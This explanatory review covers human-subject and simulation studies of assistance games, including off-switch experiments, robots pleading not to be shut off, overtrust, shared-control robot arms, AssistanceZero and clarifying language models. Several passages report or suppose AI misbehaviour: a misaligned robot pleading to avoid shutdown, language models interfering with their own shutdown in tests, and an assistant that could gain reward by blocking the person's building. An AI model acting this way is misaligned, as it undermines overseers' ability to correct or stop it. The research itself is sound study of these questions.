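| Expects teaching | Teaching | 100% | 100% |

When 30% of people want the first shape, a robot that expects teaching does better than a literal one if more than about one person in seven teaches. When only 10% want it, more than three-quarters have to teach, a larger share than Milli and Dragan found. But the literal robot is then right 90% of the time because it always builds the second shape, so the people who want the first shape never get it, whatever they do. With the robot that expects teaching, they can always get it, and someone who gets the wrong shape by accident can learn to put her block on top next time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have not tested whether real people would learn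 this.

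## Do real people behave like the humans in these games?

Short computer programs play most of the humans in these games. The learner in the assistive bandit follows a fixed rule, the owner of the off switch decides whether to press it based on what the robot's action is worth to her, and the person giving orders makes mistakes that don't depend on the robot. Psychologists and roboticists have run experiments relevant to all three assumptions, usually to answer other questions.

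### Playing slot machines with an adviser

The experiment closest to the assistive bandit comes from the same Berkeley group. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues had 52 people play six slot machines online for 30 pulls at a time. Each machine paid between 0 and 4 points, with fixed probabilities that the players did not know. Everyone played alone and with each of four advising algorithms. In each round with an algorithm, the player named the machine she wanted, saw the algorithm's suggestion, and could then pull any machine.

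Here the person acted and the algorithm only advised, unlike in the assistive bandit. The algorithms also saw every reward, which Chan's robots never did.

Two of the advisers added a bonus to each arm's average reward and suggested the arm with the highest total. The bonus was

√(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of pulls so far and nᵢ is how many of them went to arm i. After 20 pulls, an arm that the player has tried twice gets a bonus of 1.73, and one she has tried ten times gets 0.77, so the algorithm favours neglected arms. A "horizon-aware" version shrank the bonus steadily to zero by the last pull, when there is nothing left to explore for. The remaining two advisers suggested the arm with the best average so far, except that one chose at random 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time.

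People playing alone had an average regret of 23. Among the advisers playing alone, the ordinary bonus algorithm also scored 23, its horizon-aware version 22, the mostly greedy algorithm 36 and the mostly random one 40. Only the horizon-aware adviser improved people's play, and people who played with its advice did better than either people or the adviser alone.

An adviser's own skill was a poor predictor of how much it helped. The two bonus algorithms differed by only 1 point when they played alone, but people did 6 points better with the horizon-aware one. The paper calls this difference significant, though its summary of the pairwise tests lists only differences from the mostly random adviser. When playing alone, the mostly greedy algorithm did 13 points worse than the ordinary bonus algorithm, yet people did about equally well with either. Chan and colleagues had similarly found that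 a better learner in the human's role was not always a better partner.

When players got advice, they switched from the arm they had named to the suggested one only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but their later choices changed. People playing alone took an average of 5.4 pulls to try an arm that the horizon-aware algorithm would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, they took fewer than 2.

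The simulated humans in the assistive bandit learn from the robot's pulls only through the rewards. A real person who watches a robot pull an arm may also take the pull as a hint that the arm is good. If the robot kept pulling the familiar arm, it would then seem to confirm that this arm is the best one. If it explored on her behalf, she might take its pulls as recommendations, even though it knows nothing about those arms. Her next requests would partly reflect the robot's own behaviour, and the robot would mistake that influence for evidence about her rewards.

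*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had been advised by a biased AI kept making its errors after the advice stopped. They did not improve over the unassisted trials, and they carried the bias into ambiguous cases.

### How people explore

Pandya and colleagues also grouped people by how they explored when they played alone. In one group, 21 players tried nearly every machine and then settled on one or two. In the other, 31 players kept trying all of them at about the same rate. Of the group that settled, 57% got their best score with the horizon-aware adviser, which also explores early and settles later. With its help, their regret fell to 16. Only 16% of the group that kept exploring did best with that adviser, while 39% did best with the mostly greedy one.

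This suggests that people do better with an adviser that explores as they do, but the evidence is weak. The researchers sorted the players by hand after seeing how they had played. In the group that kept exploring, average regret was about the same with either adviser, because the people who did better with the horizon-aware adviser gained more than those who did better with the other one. Among the earlier bandit experiments that Pandya and colleagues review, some found that people explore too much, some found that they explore too little, and one found both.

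In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the learner that followed win-stay-lose-shift gained most from a robot, but real players do not follow this rule closely. In *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine (Glx) levels predict general psychopathology* (2025), a study of brain chemistry and mental health, 52 people played a two-armed bandit. They stayed with an arm after 84.5% of wins, but also after 79.3% of losses, when the rule requires switching.

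A robot could learn very little from requests like these. If it starts with a 50% probability that the last pull won, a request for the same arm raises that to 52%, and a request for the other arm lowers it to 43%. On average, each request carries about 0.003 bits of information about the last reward, compared with 1 bit from someone who follows the rule exactly. A few people may follow the rule despite the low average, and a robot could learn more from a long run of requests. But the theorem that a robot with a win-stay-lose-shift partner can match the lowest possible regret does not apply to players like these.

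Researchers who fit the rule to people have to loosen it. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) adds a single probability of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribes. If wins and losses were equally common, the 52 players above would have followed the rule 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* (2017) allows one probability for staying after a win and another for leaving after a loss. That could reproduce the players' figures, but someone who leaves after only a fifth of her losses is breaking the rule most of the times she loses.

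Learning models fit better. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, set out a basic version that behavioural scientists use. The player keeps a value vᵢ for each arm, starting at zero, and after every round changes it to

vᵢ + α(rᵢ − vᵢ),

where rᵢ is 1 if she pulled arm i and it paid, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. She then picks arm i with a probability proportional to exp(vᵢ/β), which is the noisily rational formula again. (Zhu and colleagues write it with a sensitivity to reward, equal to 1/β.) So that part of the games' picture of people has held up as a working model.

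Unlike the simulated humans in the games, people in this model forget. Suppose α is 0.3, and a player pulls arm A and then arm B, each of which pays. B now has a value of 0.3, but A's value has faded from 0.3 to 0.21. With a noise level of 0.2, she next picks B 61% of the time, although the two arms have identical records. The noisily greedy learner in Chan and colleagues' simulations would value the arms equally, because she never forgets. The model that best fitted the 52 players also included a decay rate.

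Forgetting matters for the plan in which the robot explores in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Between rounds 81 and 100, a player with a learning rate of 0.3 keeps only about a thousandth of what she learned from a single good pull. The gaps keep growing, so she has mostly forgotten what she learned from one exploring pull before the next. The proof that this plan works covers people who remember every reward equally, and a forgetful person might need several exploring pulls in a row.

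People also differ greatly from one another. *Differential effects of reward and punishment in decision making under uncertainty* (2014) described each participant with a separate set of learning parameters, which stayed constant throughout the task. This supports the games' assumption that a person keeps to one way of learning. But most participants learned faster after a win than after a loss, and chose more randomly after a loss. A model with a single noise level would fail to capture that extra randomness, and a model fitted to one person would predict another person badly.

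To work out her settings as it goes along, a robot would have to fit one of these models, and Zhu and colleagues show that this is not a convex problem. A search can therefore stop at settings that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall, and finding the best may take exponential time in the worst case. They instead solve an easier, convex problem, which is about as accurate as the leading methods and much faster. This work assumes that the researcher can see the rewards, which a robot in the assistive bandit cannot.

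### Why people leave a robot switched on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. The robot was Nao, a small humanoid that an experimenter controlled entirely from another room. Each of 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with it, planning a week and answering questions about their tastes. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

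Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Among those who switched it off, the plea raised the average delay from 4.7 to 10.0 seconds. Whether the robot had been chatty and personal beforehand made no significant difference to whether people pressed the button. Of the 14 who left it on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Others mentioned having a free choice, curiosity, surprise or fear of doing something wrong.

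Some people leave a robot on when it asks them to, even after a human has told them to switch it off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students before a task with a Nao robot that they must switch it off at the end. When the students went to do so, the robot pleaded that it was afraid of the dark, and 35 of them left it on. Students who had supervised the robot during the task were no more likely to switch it off than those who had worked as its equal, though they refused its request faster. Every student heard the plea, so the experiment cannot show how many would have left the robot on without it.

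If she pities the robot, then leaving it on is worth more to her, so she could still be acting only on U, the action's value to her. But the robot would then have changed U, or her reading of it, by talking, which the off-switch game doesn't allow.

Adding that move does limited damage if the robot shares her reward. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that an action is worth 10 to her and otherwise expects it to be worth −10. She judges perfectly on her own, but when she would have pressed the switch, a plea stops her 30% of the time. Waiting quietly is worth 6, waiting and pleading is worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.8, and acting at once is worth 2. The robot does best by waiting quietly, as Russell's argument about masking the signal implies. A robot with the wrong reward function, like the one in Carey's example, counts every press as a loss. It would plead, and with some people it would not need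 to disable the switch.

People also switch robots off for reasons unrelated to anything the robot did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want a robot to treat being switched off as evidence that its estimate of U was wrong. But in the half of Horstmann's experiment where the robot did not protest, 41 of 42 people switched it off even though it had done nothing wrong, because the session was over and someone had mentioned the button. A robot that took those presses as criticism would learn something false. It needs to know whether a person pressed the button because they disapproved of its plan or because the session had ended.

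People read meaning into a shutdown even when the machine has no face. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch. The researcher then asked them to turn the arm off so that it would not overheat. For half of the students, the motors all cut out at once, as is usual, and 17 of these 20 described the shutdown in terms such as "dying". For the other half, the arm folded slowly inward before the power went off, and only three of 20 described the shutdown negatively.

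The researcher asked everyone to press the button, so the experiment measured how people interpreted the shutdown, not whether they were willing to cause it. The gentler ending might make people more willing to use the switch next time, or less willing, since students who saw it rated the arm as more intelligent, likeable and alive. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck's group, which Őrsi and colleagues describe, everyone switched the robot off, but people hesitated almost three times as long when it had been intelligent and agreeable.

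### When people trust the robot more than themselves

Leaving a decision to a person is useful only if she uses her own judgement, but several experiments have found that people give it up.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best known of these experiments, in which a robot led people to a meeting room and the corridor outside was later filled with artificial smoke. The 42 volunteers were mostly college students, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped and an experimenter said it was broken. When the alarm went off, the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked door they had come in by, and they followed it however badly it had performed before. People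 questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

In Robinette's earlier studies in virtual environments, people did not follow a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that a sense of real danger may increase misplaced trust. That would contradict a central assumption of noisy rationality, that errors become rarer as the stakes grow. But the virtual and physical studies also differ in other ways, and a volunteer may reasonably assume that a university would not put her in real danger.

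The result also depends on who else is there. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which most people followed a crowd running to a different exit instead of following the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions another group's experiment in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 study, warns that laboratory results may not predict what people do in a real emergency.

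In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured how often people give way to a robot. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. The robot agreed or disagreed with their first answer at random. It had told them it could be wrong, and they never found out which answers were correct.

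| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A life-sized robot had no more influence than one on a screen. A machine that gave its opinion only in a text box changed people's answers 65.1% of the time, nearly as often as a talking humanoid did.

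On these figures, a robot has less incentive to wait for a person's decision if it gives its own opinion first. The robot that is 60% sure of its action has a waiting incentive of 1.2 if it asks, without comment, a person who judges correctly 72.1% of the time. If it first recommends the action, and she abandons 58.3% of her objections whether or not they are right, she blocks 58.3% fewer bad actions and 58.3% fewer good ones. The incentive then falls to 41.7% of its former size, or 0.5, and it would reach zero if she gave way every time.

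Holbrook's participants gave way more than half the time, while Pandya's players switched only about once per game, perhaps because Pandya's players had more evidence of their own. They saw the reward from every pull, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and no feedback. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who kept their answers had started out 66% confident on average, and those who reversed them 49%. People may defer mainly when they are unsure and cannot check, which is also when a designer would most want an independent opinion.

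The subject of the advice also matters. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, people often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and nobody reported following its advice blindly. This is encouraging for value alignment, which concerns what people want. But people were describing their own reasons, and Holbrook's participants might not have reported following advice blindly either.

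### Sharing control instead of handing it over

In the off-switch and obey-or-disobey games, either the person or the robot makes the final decision. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests an arrangement in between, in which an AI removes the options it rates as poor and the person chooses among the rest.

In one experiment, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and then the fire could spread. The AI scored every burning tile from 0 to 1 and let the player choose any tile whose score, after a small random boost, came within ε of the best. If the scores were 1, 0.95 and 0.6 and ε was 0.1, the player could normally choose between the first two tiles. With ε at 1, the player could choose freely, and with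 ε at 0, the AI in effect made the choice.

The average reward, roughly minus the number of tiles lost, was highest with an ε of about 0.1. It was then 29.65% better than when people played alone and 2.31% better than when the AI played alone. The AI was far better at the game than unaided people, so most of the improvement over them came from letting it rule out options. People still added something, since the small gain over the AI alone was statistically significant.

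The researchers found the best value of ε by treating the search as a separate bandit problem, in which each value is an arm and each game is a pull. They proved that a small change in ε can change the average reward only slightly, so a poor result at one value is also evidence against nearby values. Their algorithm uses this to discard whole ranges of values and search the promising ranges more finely.

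This design does not rely on a person to judge when to trust the machine, which the evacuation and missile experiments suggest people do badly. The fire game could not reveal the design's main drawback, because the experimenters wrote the scoring rule and so the AI had the right goal. If that goal had left out something that mattered to the player, such as a house on one of the tiles, the AI might have removed the option she wanted, and she could not have overruled it. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game and that high-stakes uses would need to take safety into account.

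### Which assumptions hold up

| Assumption about the person | What experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| She chooses better options more often, with some noise | Roughly right, and standard in models of bandit play |
| Her way of learning stays the same during a task | Roughly right in one study |
| One noise level describes all her choices | Wrong: most people choose more randomly after a loss |
| She follows a simple rule such as win-stay-lose-shift | Wrong for the average player |
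| She remembers all her rewards equally | Probably wrong: models with forgetting fit well |
| The robot's behaviour affects her only through rewards | Probably wrong: advice changes later choices |
| She presses the switch only because of the action's value | Wrong: a plea stops about a third of people, and habit makes others press |
| Her judgement is independent of the robot's | Wrong when she is unsure and cannot check |
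| She is more likely to stop an action the worse it is | Untested in these experiments |
| A robot that misreads her learning can trap her on a poor arm | Untested with real people in these experiments |

The noisily rational formula predicts people's choices best when they face the options alone. Most of the experiments in which it predicts poorly involve a machine that talks, points or makes suggestions, which the simulated humans in the three games cannot react to.

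The most important gap in the evidence is how the chance that a person stops an action varies with the action's value, because the robot's incentive to wait depends directly on this relation. The people who switched off the Nao robot had nothing at stake. A better test would give people a robot whose proposals could win or lose them different sums of money, and record which proposals they stopped. A designer could then use measured error rates in the formula instead of an assumed noise level.

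The assistive bandit has not been tested in an experiment where a robot intercepts a real learner's requests without seeing her rewards. The lock-in theorem predicts that a robot that pulls each learner's most-requested arm will leave some learners stuck. But a real learner might notice that the robot was not doing as she asked and start asking differently.

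## Do the results hold on robots and in larger tasks?

A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee starts each movement where the last one ended, whereas each round of the obey-or-disobey game starts afresh. If the arm swings the wrong way, it has to swing back, and it may hit someone or spill the coffee first. The person steering it with a joystick gives a continuous stream of small orders, and the robot can follow each one partly. It has to respond before she notices a delay, so it has little time to calculate. Even with more time, it couldn't plan exactly, because it would have to weigh every path the arm might take against every goal she might have and everything her later movements might reveal.

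Experiments in these settings therefore rely on approximate planning. Most study one part of a game at a time, such as a hidden goal or an incomplete list of what matters to the person.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

Some people with disabilities use a robot arm to pick things up. The robot's hand can move in three directions and turn around three axes, but a typical joystick controls only two of these movements at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. The robot could do much of this work if it could infer which object she wanted. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had the robot estimate how likely she was to want each object, as in an assistance game. The robot treats her as noisily rational and updates its estimates with every movement of the joystick.

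The robot chooses the movement that would help most on average, weighting each possible object by the probability it assigns to her wanting it. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a cup and a block. Moving forward brings the hand 1 cm closer to both, so the average gain is 1 cm. Moving left brings the hand 1 cm closer to the cup but 1 cm further from the block, so the average gain is 0. The robot therefore moves forward, which helps her even though it hasn't yet identified which object she wants.

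With this calculation, the robot acts as if it will learn her goal at the next step, so it never has a reason to move just to find out what she wants, whereas Chan's robots did explore for that purpose. Javdani and colleagues see this as an advantage, because she is steering all the time and so reveals her goal anyway. Earlier work also suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as something to query.

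In the first test, 10 people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up three objects. They were faster and moved the joystick less with this method than with an older one, which helps only once it is confident about a single goal. Yet they leaned towards the older method, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the older method) to 7 (the new one), although this was not statistically significant with so few people. They felt significantly more in control with the older method. One user noticed being faster with the new method but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

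In the second, harder test, 22 people used a fork attached to the arm to try to spear one of three bites of food. They steered without help and with each of the two methods, and they also tried a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite for them. Full autonomy was fastest, followed by the new method. This time, users ranked the new method above the older one. The older method gave no help for the first 29 seconds on average, and by then users had done the tedious job of turning the fork. The whole task took 18.5 seconds with the new method.

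Although full autonomy was fast, users on average ranked it below steering with no help. The difference was not statistically significant. One user complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

The feeding test also produced a small physical version of the problem in Carey's game. The robot's camera sometimes gave a slightly wrong position for a bite. Users who noticed could nudge the fork into line, but the robot kept moving it back. Its model allowed for uncertainty about which bite they wanted but not about where the bites were, so it could not treat the nudge as a correction.

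In a third test, with 28 people, a robot stamped gift boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. A robot that kept revising its estimate of which box the person would work on next never came within 8 cm of the person's hand. One that made a prediction and stuck to it was that close 0.44% of the time. The first robot was slower because it was more cautious, taking 65 seconds compared with 57. People's ratings depended on whether the robot had come that close to their hand, and after accounting for this, the robot's method made no significant difference.

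### What people give up when the robot helps

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured the loss of control directly. Their robot arm combined two commands:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command,

where α runs from 0, for no help, to 1, for full autonomy. Obedience becomes a matter of degree here. If she pushes the joystick forward and the robot wants to go left with equal force, the arm moves 18° away from her command at α = 0.25, 45° away at 0.5 and 72° away at 0.75.

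The 24 participants guided the arm towards a small can at different levels of help, without knowing the level. With more help, the arm took shorter paths, but people agreed less that they were controlling it. Across all trials, people tended to feel more in control when the path was longer (a correlation of 0.52). In some trials with a lot of help, though, the path was nearly straight and the participant still felt reasonably in control. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor the angle between the person's command and its own movement, and help less when the angle grows too large.

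Participants then chose α themselves with a dial. In 54% of the 192 trials they kept it at or near 0.5, in 20% they used almost full autonomy, and in 5% they refused all help. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials participants didn't touch it during the task, so the most common setting may only reflect the default. The results may also not carry over to people with disabilities, the intended users. However, in an earlier three-week study that Collier and colleagues describe, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied steering a robotic arm themselves than with full autonomy, even though full autonomy took them less effort.

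These studies don't contradict the proof that an ideal robot never does worse than an obedient one, because that proof concerns the person's whole reward. If she cares about being in control and the robot counts only speed and distance, control is a feature missing from the robot's model. Suppose the robot overrides her and saves her time worth 5 points, but being overridden lowers her reward by 7. The robot will calculate an autonomy advantage of 5 when the true figure is −2. This problem doesn't arise in the game because its simulated person has no feelings about who decides.

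### When no feature explains a correction

Milli and colleagues found that missing features did the most damage in the obey-or-disobey game. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied the same fault on a robot arm that learns when people push it. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup and tracks only its height above the table. A person twists the robot's hand to hold the cup upright, which also lowers the hand slightly. An ordinary learning robot would infer that she wants the cup lower.

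The proposed remedy is to stop treating her noise level as fixed. For every push, the robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it tracks. It then estimates

noise level ∝ (size of her push)² − (size of the smallest push)².

If she pushes straight down with a force of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, the squares of the two forces differ by about 1. If she twists the hand with a force of 5 when a push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much, the squares differ by 24. Most of her effort in the second case had no effect on anything the robot tracks. She might just be clumsy, but more likely she cares about something the robot doesn't track.

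The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features explain the push, using pushes that the researchers recorded from 12 people. It then multiplies the usual change to its weights by that probability, so at 10% it makes a tenth of the usual change.

Another 12 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, tried the method on four tasks. The robot learned as well as an ordinary robot when they corrected something it tracked. When they corrected something it didn't track, its behaviour was significantly closer than the ordinary robot's to what they had been told to teach. Participants also reported less unwanted learning. But they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because it still had no way to learn the missing feature.

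The robot arm makes a graded judgement about every push, whereas the detection rule in the obedience game is applied once, after a trial period. The arm also cannot fall back on obeying, because a push shows only which way to change, not a whole movement. It goes back to its old plan instead, so someone who wants the cup upright may have to correct the arm every time.

Both tests can miss a fault when the features the robot tracks happen to fit the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues asked people to move the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot didn't track the cup's distance from the person. From one starting position, none of its features explained the movements, and it correctly had little confidence in any of them. From another, some people's movements also took the cup away from a laptop. The robot did track distance from the laptop, and it became confident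 that these people were trying to protect the laptop.

The test can also raise a false alarm. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to drop to the table at once and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise even though the robot tracked the right feature. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to work out what they wanted. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people move.

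This complicates the advice to give a robot too many features rather than too few. Extra features also make it more likely that some combination will explain whatever the person does, so the robot needs more varied evidence to detect any that are still missing.

### Inferring one of 10⁴⁰⁰ buildings

A robot can list every possible goal when a person wants one of two shapes or one of three bites. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan. They share a reward of 1 for each block that either correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

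The assistant uses a neural network, rather than a list of possible houses, to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position from everything the two have done so far. A mistake lowers the score as much as a correct block raises it, so the assistant does better to leave a gap for now unless one type of block has a probability above 50%.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. It had to learn to infer the plan and to act on its inferences at the same time, from a reward that also depended on what the person did. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

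AssistanceZero separates inferring from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game exactly because it knows the rules, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are right, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both. The search picks a move for the assistant, samples a likely response from the person, estimates the reward by averaging over the network's predictions of which blocks are right, and continues from there.

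The search treats the assistant's possible moves much like the arms of a bandit. At each step it tries the move with the highest

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, p is the probability the network gives to choosing it, N is the number of tries of all moves from that position, n is the number of tries of this move, and c sets how much to explore. With c = 1, p = 0.2 and N = 100, an untried move gets a bonus of 2, and one that the search has tried nine times gets 0.2. After each batch of games, the network trains on the search's choices and on what the person actually did and wanted.

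Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated person on 1,000 houses that the assistant had not trained on. Working alone, the simulated person took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated person took 158 actions and the pair completed 80% of the house, including 27 percentage points built by the assistant. The best assistant trained with PPO built 7 percentage points. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to choose good moves without it.

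### How much depends on the simulated person

An assistant that trains with a simulated person learns to help that person. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight simulated players with five real people, whom they had recorded over 18 games. Four of the eight show the pattern:

| Simulated player | Error in predicting real players' actions | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
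|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, with random errors | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| Seeks reward, using search | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates real players | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates real players and plans ahead | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | | 42% | 95% |

The first player, which approximates the noisily rational person of the toy games, was the worst at predicting what people did and built far too fast. The pure imitator predicted people well but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. A player that combined imitation with planning was realistic in both respects, although the researchers chose the balance between imitation and planning partly because it matched people's speed.

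They then trained one assistant with each of the eight players and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two pure reward-seekers did worst. This resembles the result for Chan's mismatched robots, but here researchers could compare the simulated people with real ones. Noisy rationality may describe a choice between two slot machines well enough but still be a poor model of someone building a house, who follows habits, looks around and works in a particular order.

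With the player that imitates and plans, the trained assistant cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human helper, which is similar to an early stage in training chatbots, cut them only to 241.

In the study with real players, 16 participants each built one house plan five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and without knowing which helper they had. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

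Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. It did this without being programmed to, because it treated her action as evidence about the plan, as the robots in the smaller games do.

This is the best evidence that assistance games can work with many possible goals and real people, but it covers only part of what the toy games are about. The players copied a fixed, visible plan, so they had nothing to discover about their own tastes. The reward counted every block and nothing else, so it had no missing features. The assistant also had no off switch to protect or disable.

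A designer could easily lose the game's safety properties, as one of the failed PPO versions shows. To make the reward less noisy, the researchers scored the assistant only on the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

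### Coaching someone who is still learning

In the assistive bandit, a person learns as much from an arm the robot pulls as from one she pulls herself. But physical skills take practice, and a beginner gets little of it if a robot flies her drone perfectly for her. Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore built a coach that sometimes lets learners fail (*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

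They argue that coaching is not an assistance game, because the learner and the coach want different things. The learner wants good laps now and will rely on the coach to get them. The coach's reward is the "value of independence", the total reward she would earn from then on if it stopped helping. The conflict assumes that she cares only about her assisted laps. Suppose an assisted lap is worth 10 to her and an unaided one is worth 4, but the unaided lap improves each of her next ten solo laps by 1. If she counts those later laps, the unaided lap is worth 14, and a coach that shared her reward would also let her fly alone.

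The coach blends its controls with the learner's, as in the robot-arm studies, but decides from moment to moment how much to help. It was trained on simulated learners whose actions were noisily rational and became less noisy as their skill grew. Successes helped beginners most, and failures helped skilled learners more than beginners. With real people, the coach estimated skill from how quickly they flew between gates.

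In a drone-racing simulator, 33 people trained for about 40 minutes, 11 assigned to each of three coaches. They flew two laps before the training and two after.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts its help to the learner | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Reduces its help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Helps only as much as needed to finish safely | 6.2% | 1.1 |

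The adaptive coach was the only one whose learners improved significantly on both measures. But the results don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that it significantly outperformed the other two. The direct comparisons had p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, so with such small groups the differences between coaches could be due to chance. The study also had no group that practised without a coach, so some of the improvement may come from practice alone.

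### Language models

Unlike the robots in the games, large language models are not built to hold an explicit belief about a user's reward, so the off-switch theorem makes no direct prediction about them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. It also notes that the tests did not involve tasks where the models would cause significant harm.

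Models can also be poor explorers. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a two-armed bandit 200 times under each of several settings, with 100 choices per game. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models at their least random setting chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games, and switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. When one arm was clearly better, they usually found it but rarely checked the other again. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and newer models may play differently. How models explore for themselves may also differ from how they work out what a user wants.

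Adding the missing belief about what the user means is one way to bring language models closer to the games. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a model list several possible meanings of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

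Suppose two meanings are equally likely, and the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. Asking a question first leads to the right response but subtracts 0.2, leaving 0.8, so the system asks. If the user can correct a wrong response afterwards, and the correction subtracts 0.3, acting first is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the system acts without asking. In cooking tasks with simulated users, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

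Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models with assistance games. One model would play a user with a task in mind, and the assistant would talk to this user without seeing the task. Another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. In programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user cannot see. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and to fix bugs that the user would never notice.

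They expect this to reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the user would not fool the judge. That depends on the judge knowing everything the user cares about. If the written task leaves something out, the assistant again has the wrong reward function, and the simulated user may not complain about the omission as a real one would.
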